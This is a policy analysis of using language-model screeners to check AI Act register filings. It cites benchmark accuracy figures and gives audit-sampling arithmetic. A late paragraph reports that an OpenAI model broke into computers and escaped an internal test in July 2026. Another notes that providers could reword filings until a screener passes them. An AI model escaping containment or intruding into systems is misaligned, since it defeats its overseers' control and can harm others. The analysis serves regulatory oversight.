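A language model could read every entry and assessment in a register, which no authority has enough staff to do. Several recent tests give some idea of how accurate it would be, but none used real filings.

The most recent study, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), tested eight systems' knowledge of the AI Act with 110 questions and marked the answers against experts' checklists. OpenAI's gpt-5.5, with software that retrieved relevant passages for it, met every item on the checklist for about 89 per cent of the questions. It did equally well when a simulated user warned that its first answer might contain invented material. Across all eight systems, about 31 per cent of answers to the hardest questions failed on at least one item. Specialist products were not reliably better, since only two of the five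 beat all the general-purpose systems on the overall score, which also counted things like speed and brevity.

The systems most often failed a question about the exemption, which asked whether software that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The experts wanted a clear "no", and 45 of 48 judgements went against the systems, typically because they gave an answer such as "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. The hedged answer is arguably more accurate legally, because such software would still be high-risk if it profiled people. But a screener that answers "not necessarily" to every exemption claim would refer them all to an official and save no work.

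Sorting systems into risk levels is closer to what an authority needs. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, gave a medium-sized Mistral model 339 short descriptions of AI systems, 86 of them high-risk. It labelled 88 per cent of the high-risk systems correctly, and 82 per cent of the systems it called high-risk really were. It recognised only 29 per cent of the minimal-risk systems, but most of that error probably doesn't matter here, because the reported rates imply that it put nearly all the other minimal-risk systems in the "limited" category, which is also outside the high-risk rules.

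These rates mean that the model wrongly called about 17 of the other 253 systems high-risk, or just under 7 per cent. Suppose a screener performed equally well on 1,000 exemption claims, 50 of which were wrong.

| | Files opened | Missed cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Every file the screener flags | About 108 | 44 |
| The same number chosen at random | 108 | About 5 |

Even an imperfect screener could therefore make an auditor's time about eight times as productive. The six missed cases it cleared would be among 892 other files, and a random sample of 100 of those files would have roughly an even chance of including at least one missed case. The authority would still need the random audits in its plan, partly to find out how often the screener was wrong.

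The screener probably wouldn't match those rates on real filings from 2026 providers, at least with that model. Another language model was told to write the 339 descriptions to fit a given risk level, so they weren't written to disguise anything. A provider claiming an exemption will make its product sound as harmless as it can. It could also run its draft through the same kind of screener and reword it until it passed. Newer and larger models would presumably read filings more carefully, but they can't detect a fact the provider left out. An authority could reduce the problem by having the screener compare the filing with the provider's website and manuals, where the provider has a reason to boast about what the product can do.

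The direction of a screener's errors matters more than its average score. Marino and colleagues compared ten models' scores with the median score of their legal reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten, came within one point of the reviewers on all but seven of the 120 extracts. OpenAI's o3 mini was more lenient than the reviewers on 54.2 per cent of the extracts and stricter on only 1.7 per cent. In a screener, that leniency would lead to missed cases, which nobody sees. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient, but its scores then agreed less well with the reviewers' in other respects.

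Results can also change with the model or the wording of the request. Tao and colleagues found that one chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (2025), Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues had GPT-4o list the benefits to participants in Japanese clinical research documents. With ordinary instructions it listed three to eight benefits over ten attempts, and with tailored instructions it listed two every time. This was a small pilot with one assessor and no comparison with a review board's decisions, so it supports using a model to extract facts from a file more than letting one decide. An authority that uses a screener should record which version processed each file and retest the screener on known cases after every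 update.

### When the auditor arrives too late

An audit after launch can correct a classification, but it can't undo what the system did in the meantime. If an authority picks 5 per cent of entries at random each year, a misclassified product will go 20 years on average before it is audited. A hiring tool that ranks 5,000 applicants a month would rank 60,000 in the first year. Some of those applicants could perhaps get compensation if they found out, but nobody can rerun the job competitions they lost.

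For some AI models, even an audit in the first week would be too late. Once a developer has published a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. A model that can break into computers may do so before release, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when it escaped from an internal test. An audit after the incident can't prevent it, but an investigator can still establish what went wrong, which may prevent another.

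Fines also work badly here. The deterrence formula compares the fine with what the developer saves, not with the harm. A company that saves €200,000 might cause €2 billion in damage, far more than it could pay. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so a fine above that amount doesn't deter them any further. The most dangerous classification may also be an honest mistake, and a developer that believes its model is harmless has no reason to fear an audit. OpenAI, for example, said it had underestimated what its escaped model could do.

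Sampling also works poorly for these cases. An error rate of 1 per cent may be tolerable among 5,000 office tools if auditors find some of the 50 mistakes and providers correct them. Among 100 models that could each help someone cause a disaster, the same rate means that one is in use without the necessary safeguards. An auditor who samples five of the 100 has a 95 per cent chance of not picking that model.
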